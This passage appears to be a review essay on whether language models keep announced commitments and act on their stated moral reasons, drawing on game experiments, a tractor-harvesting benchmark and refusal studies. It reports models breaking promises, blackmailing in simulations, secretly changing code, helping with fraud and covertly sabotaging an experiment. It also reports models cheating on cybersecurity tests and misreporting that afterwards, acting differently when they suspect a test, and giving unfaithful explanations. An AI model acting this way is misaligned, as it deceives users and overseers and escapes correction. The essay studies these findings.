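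The design partly explains these high rates. Three of the games have two options and three have six, and each possible announcement comes up equally often. A player that ignored its announcement would therefore break it half the time in the two-option games and five times out of six in the others, or 66.7 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini broke its announcements at that same rate. The overall average of 56.6 percent suggests that announcements influenced the models, but not much.

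Breaking an announced commitment can also help everyone. In the fishing game, three players share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total, leaving them all with nothing. Suppose a model announces that it will take two fish and the other players announce four each. If all three keep their commitments, they take ten and the lake collapses. If the model takes only one instead, the lake survives, and the model gets one fish and the others get four each.

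Shi and colleagues distinguished breaches by who gains from them. Models broke their commitments 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4 percent of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. They infer that most models are less willing to exploit others than to take a harmless gain.

That inference is doubtful, because a selfish player would also decline some of the harmful opportunities. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. Suppose a model has announced 5 and the lowest of the others has announced 2. If the model keeps its word, it gets −4 points. Choosing 1 would give it 1 point but lower the group's minimum, so this counts as a selfish opportunity. Choosing 2 would give it 2 points and harm nobody, so even a completely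 selfish player would prefer that.

The public goods game is a cleaner test because every profitable breach makes the group worse off. The table shows how often each model broke its announcement in this game when playing in groups of three. The last column gives the share of breaches across all six games in which the model's written reasoning never mentioned the announcement.

| Model | Broken in public goods game | Announcement never mentioned |
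|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 59% |

We would expect a rate of 83 percent from a player that contributes nothing, regardless of what it has announced. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, always contributed the amount it announced, in groups of every size.

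### What silence about a promise shows

The last column comes from a judge model, GPT-5.1, which rated the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches on five levels of awareness of the broken commitment. At the lowest level, the model never mentioned its announcement. At the second lowest, it mentioned the announcement but didn't acknowledge departing from it. About half of the breaches were at the lowest level. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem for most models is that they optimise payoffs without reflection, rather than that they deceive deliberately. However, by their counts, only four of the nine models had more than half of their breaches at the lowest two levels: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-30B.

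A model's failure to mention a promise is also weak evidence that the promise played no part in its decision. Models were prompted for "brief reasoning", so a model explaining its number could easily leave out something it had taken into account. OpenAI and some other providers also filter the reasoning they show. The prompt never described the announcement as a promise, and the phrase "actual action" hints that the action may differ from the announcement. The prompt also included repeated instructions to maximise the payout, so a model that broke its commitment was to some extent following instructions.

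When the models did mention their announcements, their explanations weren't always reliable. After taking five fish, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had announced zero "to encourage others to catch more". But the researchers had assigned that announcement, so Claude could not have made it for that reason. People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly explained choices they hadn't made.

In another case, Qwen3-30B argued that catching more fish "would violate my promise" and concluded that zero was best, but its recorded catch was five. The recorded choice was the most common of five answers, so the explanation may have come from a less common one. Either way, someone who read only the explanation would misjudge what the model did.

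The most serious objection is that Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models, so that every model would face the same situations, instead of having the models make their own. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably also break its own. Experiments with people give a reason to doubt this.

### Why people keep their promises

In "Promises and Partnership" (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had pairs of people play a game. The first player could end the game with $5 each, or trust the second player. The second player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12. Without messages, 44 percent of the second players cooperated, compared with 67 percent when they could first write to their partner.

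Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt. Someone who makes a promise believes that the partner now expects more, and feels bad about disappointing that expectation. But people may also want to keep their word for its own sake. Christoph Vanberg separated the two explanations in "Why Do People Keep Their Promises?" (2008) by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The deciding player knew about the switch and could see what somebody else had promised the new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, so they expected as much as before.

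About 73 percent of players cooperated when they had made the promise themselves, but only about 54 percent did when somebody else had made the promise to their new partner. The partners' expectations were similar in both cases, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, which may have removed what made Vanberg's participants keep their promises. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt told each model that the announcement was its own. Still, the results don't show whether a model would keep a commitment it had written itself.

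### Announcements the models wrote

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later examined this question with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. Groups of five copies of one model played the same six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every player first wrote a private plan. The players then announced their intentions in turn, read all the announcements and chose their actions. After seeing the results, they rated how much they trusted one another.

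The table shows how often the players broke their own announcements.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar (go out only if most stay home) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (one player must pay a cost for all) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |

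No model was generally honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in all 1,000 Weakest Link decisions but broke it in 61.9 percent of its Volunteer's Dilemma decisions. Farrell and Rabin's distinction helps explain the perfect record in Weakest Link. If everyone else makes an effort of 5, a player gets 5 points by doing the same and only 4 by making an effort of 4. An announcement of 5 is therefore self-committing, and a player doesn't need to care about promises to keep it.

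The distinction doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude broke relatively few commitments in the public goods game, where a player always gains by contributing less. Between the first and tenth rounds of that game, the share of commitments broken fell from 97 to 5 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 100 to 8 percent for Claude. The GPT-5.2 groups had largely stopped promising contributions they didn't make, but they still contributed almost nothing in the tenth round. They earned almost exactly 5 tokens per player, which is what players get when nobody contributes. The Claude groups earned 6.07, which corresponds to an average contribution of about 2 tokens, so they had become more cooperative as well as more honest.

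### Selfish words and cooperative choices

The difference between honesty and cooperation is even clearer in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner ends with 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But the only diner to order the expensive dish ends with 6.8, because the others pay most of its cost.

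| Model | Usual announcement | Usual order | Commitments broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after round 1 | Expensive | Expensive | 6 to 28% per round | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |

Llama and GPT-5.2 broke their commitments almost equally often, but GPT-5.2 promised to cooperate and didn't, while Llama announced the selfish dish and then ordered the cheap, cooperative one. Anyone who judged Llama by its announcements would have underestimated how much it cooperated, as the Llama players themselves seem to have done. They gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant that the other player would definitely defect or lie, although nearly all of them had ordered the cheap dish.

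Shi and colleagues don't establish why Llama did this. In the conditions with the most breaches, more than 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in the private plans, where the model wrote that it would announce one action and take another. This makes them look more deliberate than the breaches in the study with assigned announcements. But the prompt asked each player separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ, and the final prompt reminded the player of its plan. The plans are also model output, so they may not accurately describe how the model decided.

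Some breaches were not planned. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches followed the private plan. More often, a player announced what it intended to do, then acted differently after reading the other players' announcements. One volunteer is enough to prevent a loss for everyone, so a player has less reason to volunteer once another has promised to.

The researchers also mixed the models. A single Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players earned 0.82 points in the Diner's Dilemma, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude players, Llama earned only 0.02. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments when the other models didn't intend to keep them. This is hard to accept because the only Llama player in a group matched its order to the others' announcements just 52 to 59 percent of the time, not much better than chance with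 two dishes. In all-Llama groups, players also ordered the cheap dish when the others had announced the expensive one. A simpler explanation is that Llama often ordered the cheap dish whatever the others announced, although this doesn't explain why two Llama players among three GPT-5.2 players earned 2.85 points more than the others.

### Does talking still help?

Messages can increase cooperation even when they aren't binding. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, paired copies of four small open models in ten-round games. In half of the games, both players sent a one-sentence message before each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation from 58.6 to 82.1 percent.

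Across all four games in the study, messages also reduced how often players changed their action between rounds, from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Without messages, some models changed their action almost every round, and 91.5 percent of the Qwen players did so at every opportunity. With messages, play became reliably steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five.

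The increase in cooperation doesn't mean that players kept their promises, because the study mainly measured whether they repeated their last action. Lorè and colleagues also replayed decisions with the partner's latest message replaced by irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue." For Falcon, the irrelevant text made the next choices steadier by about as much as the real message did. For Qwen, the real message had a larger effect, which suggests that what the partner said mattered at least for that model. Irrelevant text presented as the partner's message made Qwen's choices less steady.

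A direct appeal to honesty can also reduce how often models misreport their choices. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model chose an action in a game of conflicting interests, then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who had yet to move. Because the choice came first, the test measures whether models misreport it, not whether they keep a promise. In total, the models misreported their choice in 217 of 1,152 games. When the prompt added "Remember that lying is morally wrong", the number fell to 108, and six of the eight models made fewer false reports.

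The reminder may have worked as an instruction, so its effect doesn't show that the models cared about honesty without it. False reports fell further, to 50, when the other player had already moved and a lie could no longer affect the result. Taylor and Bergen conclude that the models were sensitive to whether deception would be useful.

In repeated games, keeping a promise can also serve a player's own interests, because breaking it may lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) examined repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which people played either with an AI or with each other. Players kept 94 to 98 percent of their promises to cooperate, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Concern about later rounds can discourage a player from carrying out a threat, since punishment may prevent both players from returning to cooperation. These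 rates therefore aren't comparable with those from one-round games.

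## Does cooperation last when observation, setting or cost changes?

A player who keeps promises only to do better in later rounds has no reason to keep one made to a stranger it will never meet again. Experimenters can therefore learn something about why a model cooperates by removing such incentives. If a model refuses to write the landlord's letter because the false deadline would mislead the tenant, it should also refuse when the tenant is someone else or when nobody will read the conversation, because neither change makes the deadline true. It should also refuse when doing so brings a moderate loss, such as a missed sales target. A very large loss is a poor test because it can outweigh a sincere reason. Someone who would walk ten minutes to return a lost wallet might not fly abroad to do it.

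Cooperation can also fail to carry over for innocent reasons. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it. If that expectation fails, they go back to behaving "selfishly". She imagines a man who tells the truth almost automatically. In a world where people systematically lied, he might decide that honesty only put him at a disadvantage. His preference for sincerity was always conditional, though he had never thought about it. In her view, moral rules don't necessarily depend on such expectations.

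A model that shares with generous partners but stops sharing with strangers may be following a norm of reciprocity. To show that its statements about fairness did not guide its choices, an experimenter would have to change the partners while keeping the model's expectations of them the same. Private choices can be more revealing, since Bicchieri notes that some people claim to support a norm in public but break it in private.

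### Players who always give everything

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether players keep cooperating once they are separated from the players who encouraged them to. Groups of ten players, run on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its current wealth to contribute. The game tripled the pool and divided it equally, so a player got back 0.3 tokens for every token it put in.

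In some groups, the researchers replaced one or two players with simple programs that always contributed everything. They also varied whether players saw each individual's contribution or only the average, and whether they knew when the game would end. Without the programs, contributions typically started at about 55 percent and then declined. Adding one program almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly. Showing individual contributions helped about as much as adding one program.

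The players then took a transfer test, a single round with "9 new strangers", no history and no generous programs. Each kept only a summary of its earlier beliefs. On average, players who had spent ten rounds with generous programs gave no more than those who had not. Giving depended much more on the model. DeepSeek players gave about 4 of their 10 tokens, Gemini players remained highly generous, and GPT-4.1 players gave very little.

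Hu and colleagues conclude that the generous programs produced strategic compliance rather than an internalised norm. They point to GPT-4.1, which began as the most cooperative model but cut its contributions fastest when no generous programs were present. It gave more than it expected the others to give only when individual contributions were visible and two players always gave everything. They call this a "chameleon" effect, in which the model makes a show of cooperating under scrutiny and defects when the scrutiny ends.

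### Does strategic compliance follow?

The transfer test changed the partners, the history and the prospect of further rounds at once. A player could have followed a norm of matching others throughout and still given little to nine strangers it knew nothing about. Making contributions visible exposed each player's choice, but it also showed each player that two others were giving everything, which is good evidence that members of the group follow the norm. Isolating the effect of scrutiny would require showing a player everyone else's contributions while hiding its own.

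The results for GPT-4.1 also don't fit the chameleon explanation well. Hu and colleagues write that the model's "immediate reversion to self-interest" confirmed this explanation. But in the transfer test, GPT-4.1 stayed more cooperative after the condition in which it was supposedly only pretending to cooperate. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a "strategic mask". If both stopping and continuing to cooperate count as signs of a mask, the transfer test can't show whether GPT-4.1 cooperated strategically or because of a norm.

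Another argument compares what players gave with what they predicted the others would give. Players with generous programs in their group gave less relative to their predictions, which the researchers interpret as free-riding. Some of this may be arithmetic. Suppose every ordinary player gives 50 percent, and two of a player's nine partners give 100 percent. The partners' average is then

(2 × 100 + 7 × 50) / 9 ≈ 61 percent

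A player that predicts this correctly and keeps giving 50 percent is now 11 points below its prediction, although it is as generous as before.

Hu and colleagues also counted words in the players' reasoning, using lists of Chinese keywords. Words for cooperation appeared 1.75 times per 100 characters both in groups with no generous programs and in groups with two. The researchers take this as evidence that the players' moral thinking hadn't changed. But the cooperation list includes the words for "contribute" and "public", which players need to describe the game, and has none for fairness or duty. The counts do show that cooperative vocabulary didn't distinguish the more cooperative groups from the less cooperative ones.

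Strategic compliance is therefore possible but not established, and Gemini's generosity to strangers is evidence that some cooperation does carry over.

### What will a model pay to avoid harm?

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) varied the cost directly. A language model directs two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model can drive over the animal for free or swerve, which usually uses 2 units of fuel. Hitting a hay bale is also free, but hitting a rock uses 10 units. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the choices. A fresh copy of the model made each decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

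The instructions never mentioned the treatment of animals. According to the main version, the team's score depended on crops, teamwork and "your morality", a term it did not define. Another version left morality out. The table shows how often the models drove over what was in front of them.

| Model | Animals, morality scored | Hay bales, morality scored | Animals, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
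| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

(Sonnet 5 has no comparable figure in the last column because its reasoning was effectively off in that run.)

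The models' reasoning changed along with their conduct. When Haiku 4.5 met a pig under the moral instructions, it wrote that "a pig is a living creature" and swerved. At the same spot without those instructions, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" and drove on. Norm-citing language and restraint therefore rose together within one model. But the pig was alive both times, and without the instructions that fact wasn't enough to make Haiku swerve. Brazilek and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the models spared animals for the sake of the score or because the instruction drew their attention to consequences.

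All nine models also drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, although both are living creatures. Boars and wild geese made up 16 of Haiku's 25 kills. The researchers suspect that the models hit fewer farm animals partly because those animals are worth money, though the models may also have treated some wild animals as pests. The moral instruction did not reduce how often models took corn from a neighbour's field. The tractor stopped for each animal and the model had the option of driving around it, whereas the neighbour's crops just appeared in a list of destinations.

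### The price of swerving

Brazilek and colleagues then varied the fuel needed to swerve from 1 to 8 units. Sonnet 5 drove over 17 percent of animals when swerving took 1 unit and 38.7 percent when it took 8. Between 2 and 8 units, a 1 percent increase in the fuel needed raised the share of animals it drove over by about half a percent. GPT-5.6 Terra also drove over more animals as swerving took more fuel, but still spared about 95 percent. GPT-5-mini showed no clear response. In the regression covering all the fuel levels, four of the six models showed a reliable response.

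A model can sincerely care about animals and still make fewer detours when they take more fuel, because a consideration can matter without overriding everything else. Driving over animals when the detour takes no extra fuel is harder to reconcile with concern for them. About 22 percent of detours were free in this way, and several models still drove over the animals in some of those cases. The detours were also a small burden in practice. No tractor ran out of fuel, and Terra brought in the most corn while killing only three animals in 712 encounters.

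Ordinary instructions about the job also had a large effect on some models. The main prompt contained four points about how to drive the tractor, left over from an earlier version of the game. Removing them lowered Sonnet 5's rate from 17.8 to about 3 percent and Gemini's from 38.7 to about 4 percent. Replacing them with a neutral passage of the same length didn't bring the higher rate back, so the length of the prompt wasn't responsible. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the driving instructions put the model in the role of a machine operator, but their experiments don't establish this. They also say that such instructions override the moral one. That is too strong, because Gemini still spared most of the animals when the prompt included both, and spared none without the moral instruction.

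Commercial instructions may have a similar effect. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) examines assistants whose prompts contain goals such as maximising revenue and concludes that current safety training does not generalise to commercial deployment.

### Longer thinking and moral talk

Reasoning greatly reduced the share of animals driven over in *HarvestBench*, but only under the moral instructions. With reasoning turned off, Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3 percent of animals instead of 4.5 percent, and GPT-5-mini drove over 60.9 percent instead of 5.4 percent. Without the moral instructions, both drove over more than 90 percent, with or without reasoning.

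Allowing a model to reason more had a smaller effect. Haiku's rate fell from 8.3 percent at the lowest setting to 2.7 percent at the highest, and Sonnet 5's fell from 20.3 to 10.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 0.6 percent at every setting. There was no such pattern across models, since DeepSeek and Gemini both reasoned at length but behaved very differently.

Li and Shirado had found that reasoning made models less cooperative in games played for points. Both results would make sense if reasoning helps a model apply whatever considerations its instructions make relevant, whether moral or selfish. Neither experiment tested that explanation directly.

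The models could also send short messages to the other driver. GPT-5.6 Terra, which spared the largest share of animals, never used the words "moral" or "welfare" in about 940 messages, and it gave an animal's well-being as a reason in only 8 percent of its messages about animals. GPT-5.6 Sol spared nearly as many and never gave that reason. Gemini sometimes wrote about avoiding harm to an animal and at other times about running over a cow to save fuel. Someone who chose a model by the moral language in these messages would have overlooked the two that did the least harm.

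### When the model knows it is being tested

The models that spared animals might have guessed what the researchers were measuring. To check, Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that the shift was an evaluation. Sonnet's rate fell from 19.0 to 10.1 percent, and Haiku's fell less, from 7.5 to 5.8 percent. Both rates fell much further, to below 1 percent, when the instructions said that the treatment of animals counted towards the score.

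Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It makes good conduct in tests weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. In an invented example, a model behaves well 99 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 70 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of tests but only 5 percent of ordinary conversations, testers will see good behaviour 96 percent of the time and users about 71 percent of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

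Models may also register the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal states of six open models on real users' messages and on questions from standard tests. Given one of each, a simple measurement at the best point inside each model identified the test question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The measurement may partly reflect differences in style between the two kinds of text, so it doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested. But the lack of any mention of testing in a model's answers is weak evidence that it hasn't detected a test.

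It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on suspicion of being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about testing in open models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. The remarks may have come after the models had in effect chosen their answers, or the relevant awareness may not have appeared in words.

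Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models behave better, either. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. The test's perceived purpose matters too. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that they were testing its boundaries. This is an association, but it fits the change in Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 once they learned that animals counted.

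### Naming an objection and going ahead

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment experiments, which introduced the blackmail test that Kutasov and colleagues later used, placed 16 models in simulated companies. The researchers gave the models harmless goals, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails. Every model misbehaved in some form, according to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), an account of the work by the law firm DLA Piper. The models' reasoning appeared to acknowledge ethical violations and then justify them. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

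The experiments show that writing down a moral objection to an act is not enough to stop a model from committing it. The objection may still have some effect, because the model might have committed the act even more often without it. *ManagerBench* (2025) suggests a reason why models might act despite an objection. The models it tested judged harm much as people do, yet many consistently chose the harmful option when it advanced their goals. The paper's explanation is that they recognised the harm but gave it the wrong priority.

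The blackmail rates come from older models. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the same evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that were trained on similar scenarios. The later models' scores are therefore better evidence than those two models' scores, although the later models' training data could have included descriptions of the experiments.

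Even a morally irrelevant detail of the setting can change a model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that a different name partly detaches the model from the character it learned in safety training.

Newer models still misbehave in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling records and coaching people to disclose confidential information. The researchers deliberately searched for failures, so their rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

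In one scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder send investors a misleading figure and never described this as concealing fraud. In a closely related run, it wrote that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. The model's statements matched its actions in both runs, but the runs don't show that it refused because it had identified the harm.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less cooperative. It objected to a planned experiment on ethical grounds, then secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs. In 12 runs, Gemini mentioned that the situation might be a test. It interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so there was little sign that the suspicion made a difference. Its objection may well have been a sincere reason for interfering, but the people it worked with could no longer trust its reports.

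### Cheating and admitting it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied a more ordinary kind of rule-breaking. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside those limits, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

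| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are probably underestimates, because the automated monitor that read the transcripts could miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters as well as ability. The models cheated while taking a test, so even a model that recognises a test can break its rules. This is less surprising if the model treats the test as a measure of skill rather than honesty.

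AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. When they did mention what they had done, they often said it was allowed. AISI says this may reflect genuine misunderstanding, and that its use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

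Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for some of the other cases. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought, but in some runs they explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating, then either took it anyway or held back. The transcripts don't show how often raising the norm changes what a model does.

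## Does the stated reason decide a refusal?

When a model refuses to write the landlord's letter, it can mention the harm to the tenant in its chain of thought, in its reply, or in both. A written reason can have helped cause the refusal only if it comes before the words "I can't write this". An explanation that comes afterwards may still be accurate, just as a driver can brake hard and then correctly explain that a child had run into the road. It can also affect the model's later replies, because it stays in the conversation and is part of the input for them.

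Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026) that a model without a chain of thought has to choose between refusing and complying by the time it begins its reply. Earlier research they cite found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Unless a model without a chain of thought opens its reply with its reason, any sentences about trust come too late to influence the refusal.

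### The reasons that refusals contain

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason stated in the reply. GPT-5.5 did most of the sorting, and its labels matched human coders' labels in 72 of 77 test cases. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason in the reply | Share of refusals | Example |
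|---|---|---|
| Ethics, including harm and illegality | 70% | "A false deadline would mislead her." |
| No reason | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| The provider's rules | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow this." |
| Inability | 1% | "I can't see your tenancy records." |

Models differ widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals. The models that cited ethics most often did not always refuse most often. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest compliance rate, at 8 percent, and gave no reason for 77 percent of its refusals. Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on had the highest compliance rate, at 38 percent, yet cited ethics in 83 percent of its refusals. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can cite ethics often and still refuse less than one that usually gives no reason.

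Li and colleagues interpret an ethical reason as the model implicitly endorsing a moral judgement, and an appeal to the provider's rules as shifting responsibility elsewhere. This reasonably describes how the words come across to a user. But we can't infer from the stated reason why the model refused, since a model that refuses because of a company rule can still give harm as its reason.

Another of their results shows how easily the wording of refusals can change. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. This more likely reflects new training than a new attitude to refusing, and training could likewise change how often models cite ethics.

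### What explanations leave out

Researchers who study faithfulness test how accurately a model's explanation or chain of thought describes what produced its answer. A common method is to plant an influence on the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often for a new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasoning to support it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

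Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They added a hint about the answer to each question. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time.

Models also reason unfaithfully when nobody has planted an influence on their answer, although this seems to be much rarer in stronger models. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was bigger or later than another, and separately asked the same question with the two swapped. Models sometimes answered yes both times and gave an argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini did this for 13 percent of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did it for 0.04 percent.

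An explanation that omits one influence is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have affected the decision. Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant and cites her poor references, without mentioning (or noticing) that her accent also put him off. The references may still have mattered, and with better ones she might have got the flat. Planting a hint therefore reveals little about whether harm to the tenant is a real reason for a model's refusal. To test that, experimenters have to change the reasoning or the facts it refers to.

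### The sentence that settles a refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied whether the chain of thought affects refusals in four small open models. For each of about 2,400 harmful or borderline requests, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, without seeing the reasoning.

If a model decides before it starts to reason, the chain of thought it writes shouldn't affect its answer. To test this, the researchers compared how much scores varied across all answers to a request with how much they varied among answers that followed the same chain of thought. They measured this with the standard deviation, which is 0 when all the scores are equal and 0.5 when half the answers refuse and half comply fully. The table gives the average standard deviations.

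| Model | All answers to a request | Answers from the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The variation fell in every model, and in GPT-OSS-20B it almost disappeared. Since the request was the same each time, the different chains of thought must have caused part of the variation in outcomes. But GPT-OSS-20B usually reached the same outcome whatever it wrote. The outcome may have been fixed in most cases before it wrote any reasoning, or its reasoning may have reliably led to the same conclusion.

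The researchers tested how early in the chain of thought the outcome settles, using requests whose outcome depended almost entirely on the reasoning. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The outcome settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after a single sentence in the Llama-based DeepSeek model.

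They then tested opening sentences from this model's own reasoning, with 15 continuations for each. Two of the requests, like the landlord's, were for help deceiving third parties, one with a hoax website meant to cause panic and the other with a false story to turn voters against a politician. The table gives the average compliance score for each opening sentence.

| How the opening sentence describes the task | Hoax website | False political story |
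|---|---|---|
| A user is asking for this | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The model is helping a user who wants this | – | 0.00, 0.32 |
| The model has to produce this itself | 0.60, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.85 |

None of these nine sentences contains a moral judgement of the request. The refusals depended on whether the model, in its first sentence, treated the task as someone else's request or as its own job. For a different request, about identity theft, an opening that called the question "really concerning" led to an average score of 0.07, and one that only noted that someone was asking led to 0.00. The low score therefore didn't require an expression of concern.

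The planned deception was the same with every opening sentence, so it can't explain why the model refused in one run and complied in another. The deception may still have been necessary for the refusals, since the model might well have helped with a harmless website after any of these openings.

The text after the first sentence may also have contributed to the refusal. The first sentence may have led the model to write about harm, and that passage may then have caused it to refuse. To test this, researchers would need to keep the first sentence and remove the passage about harm.

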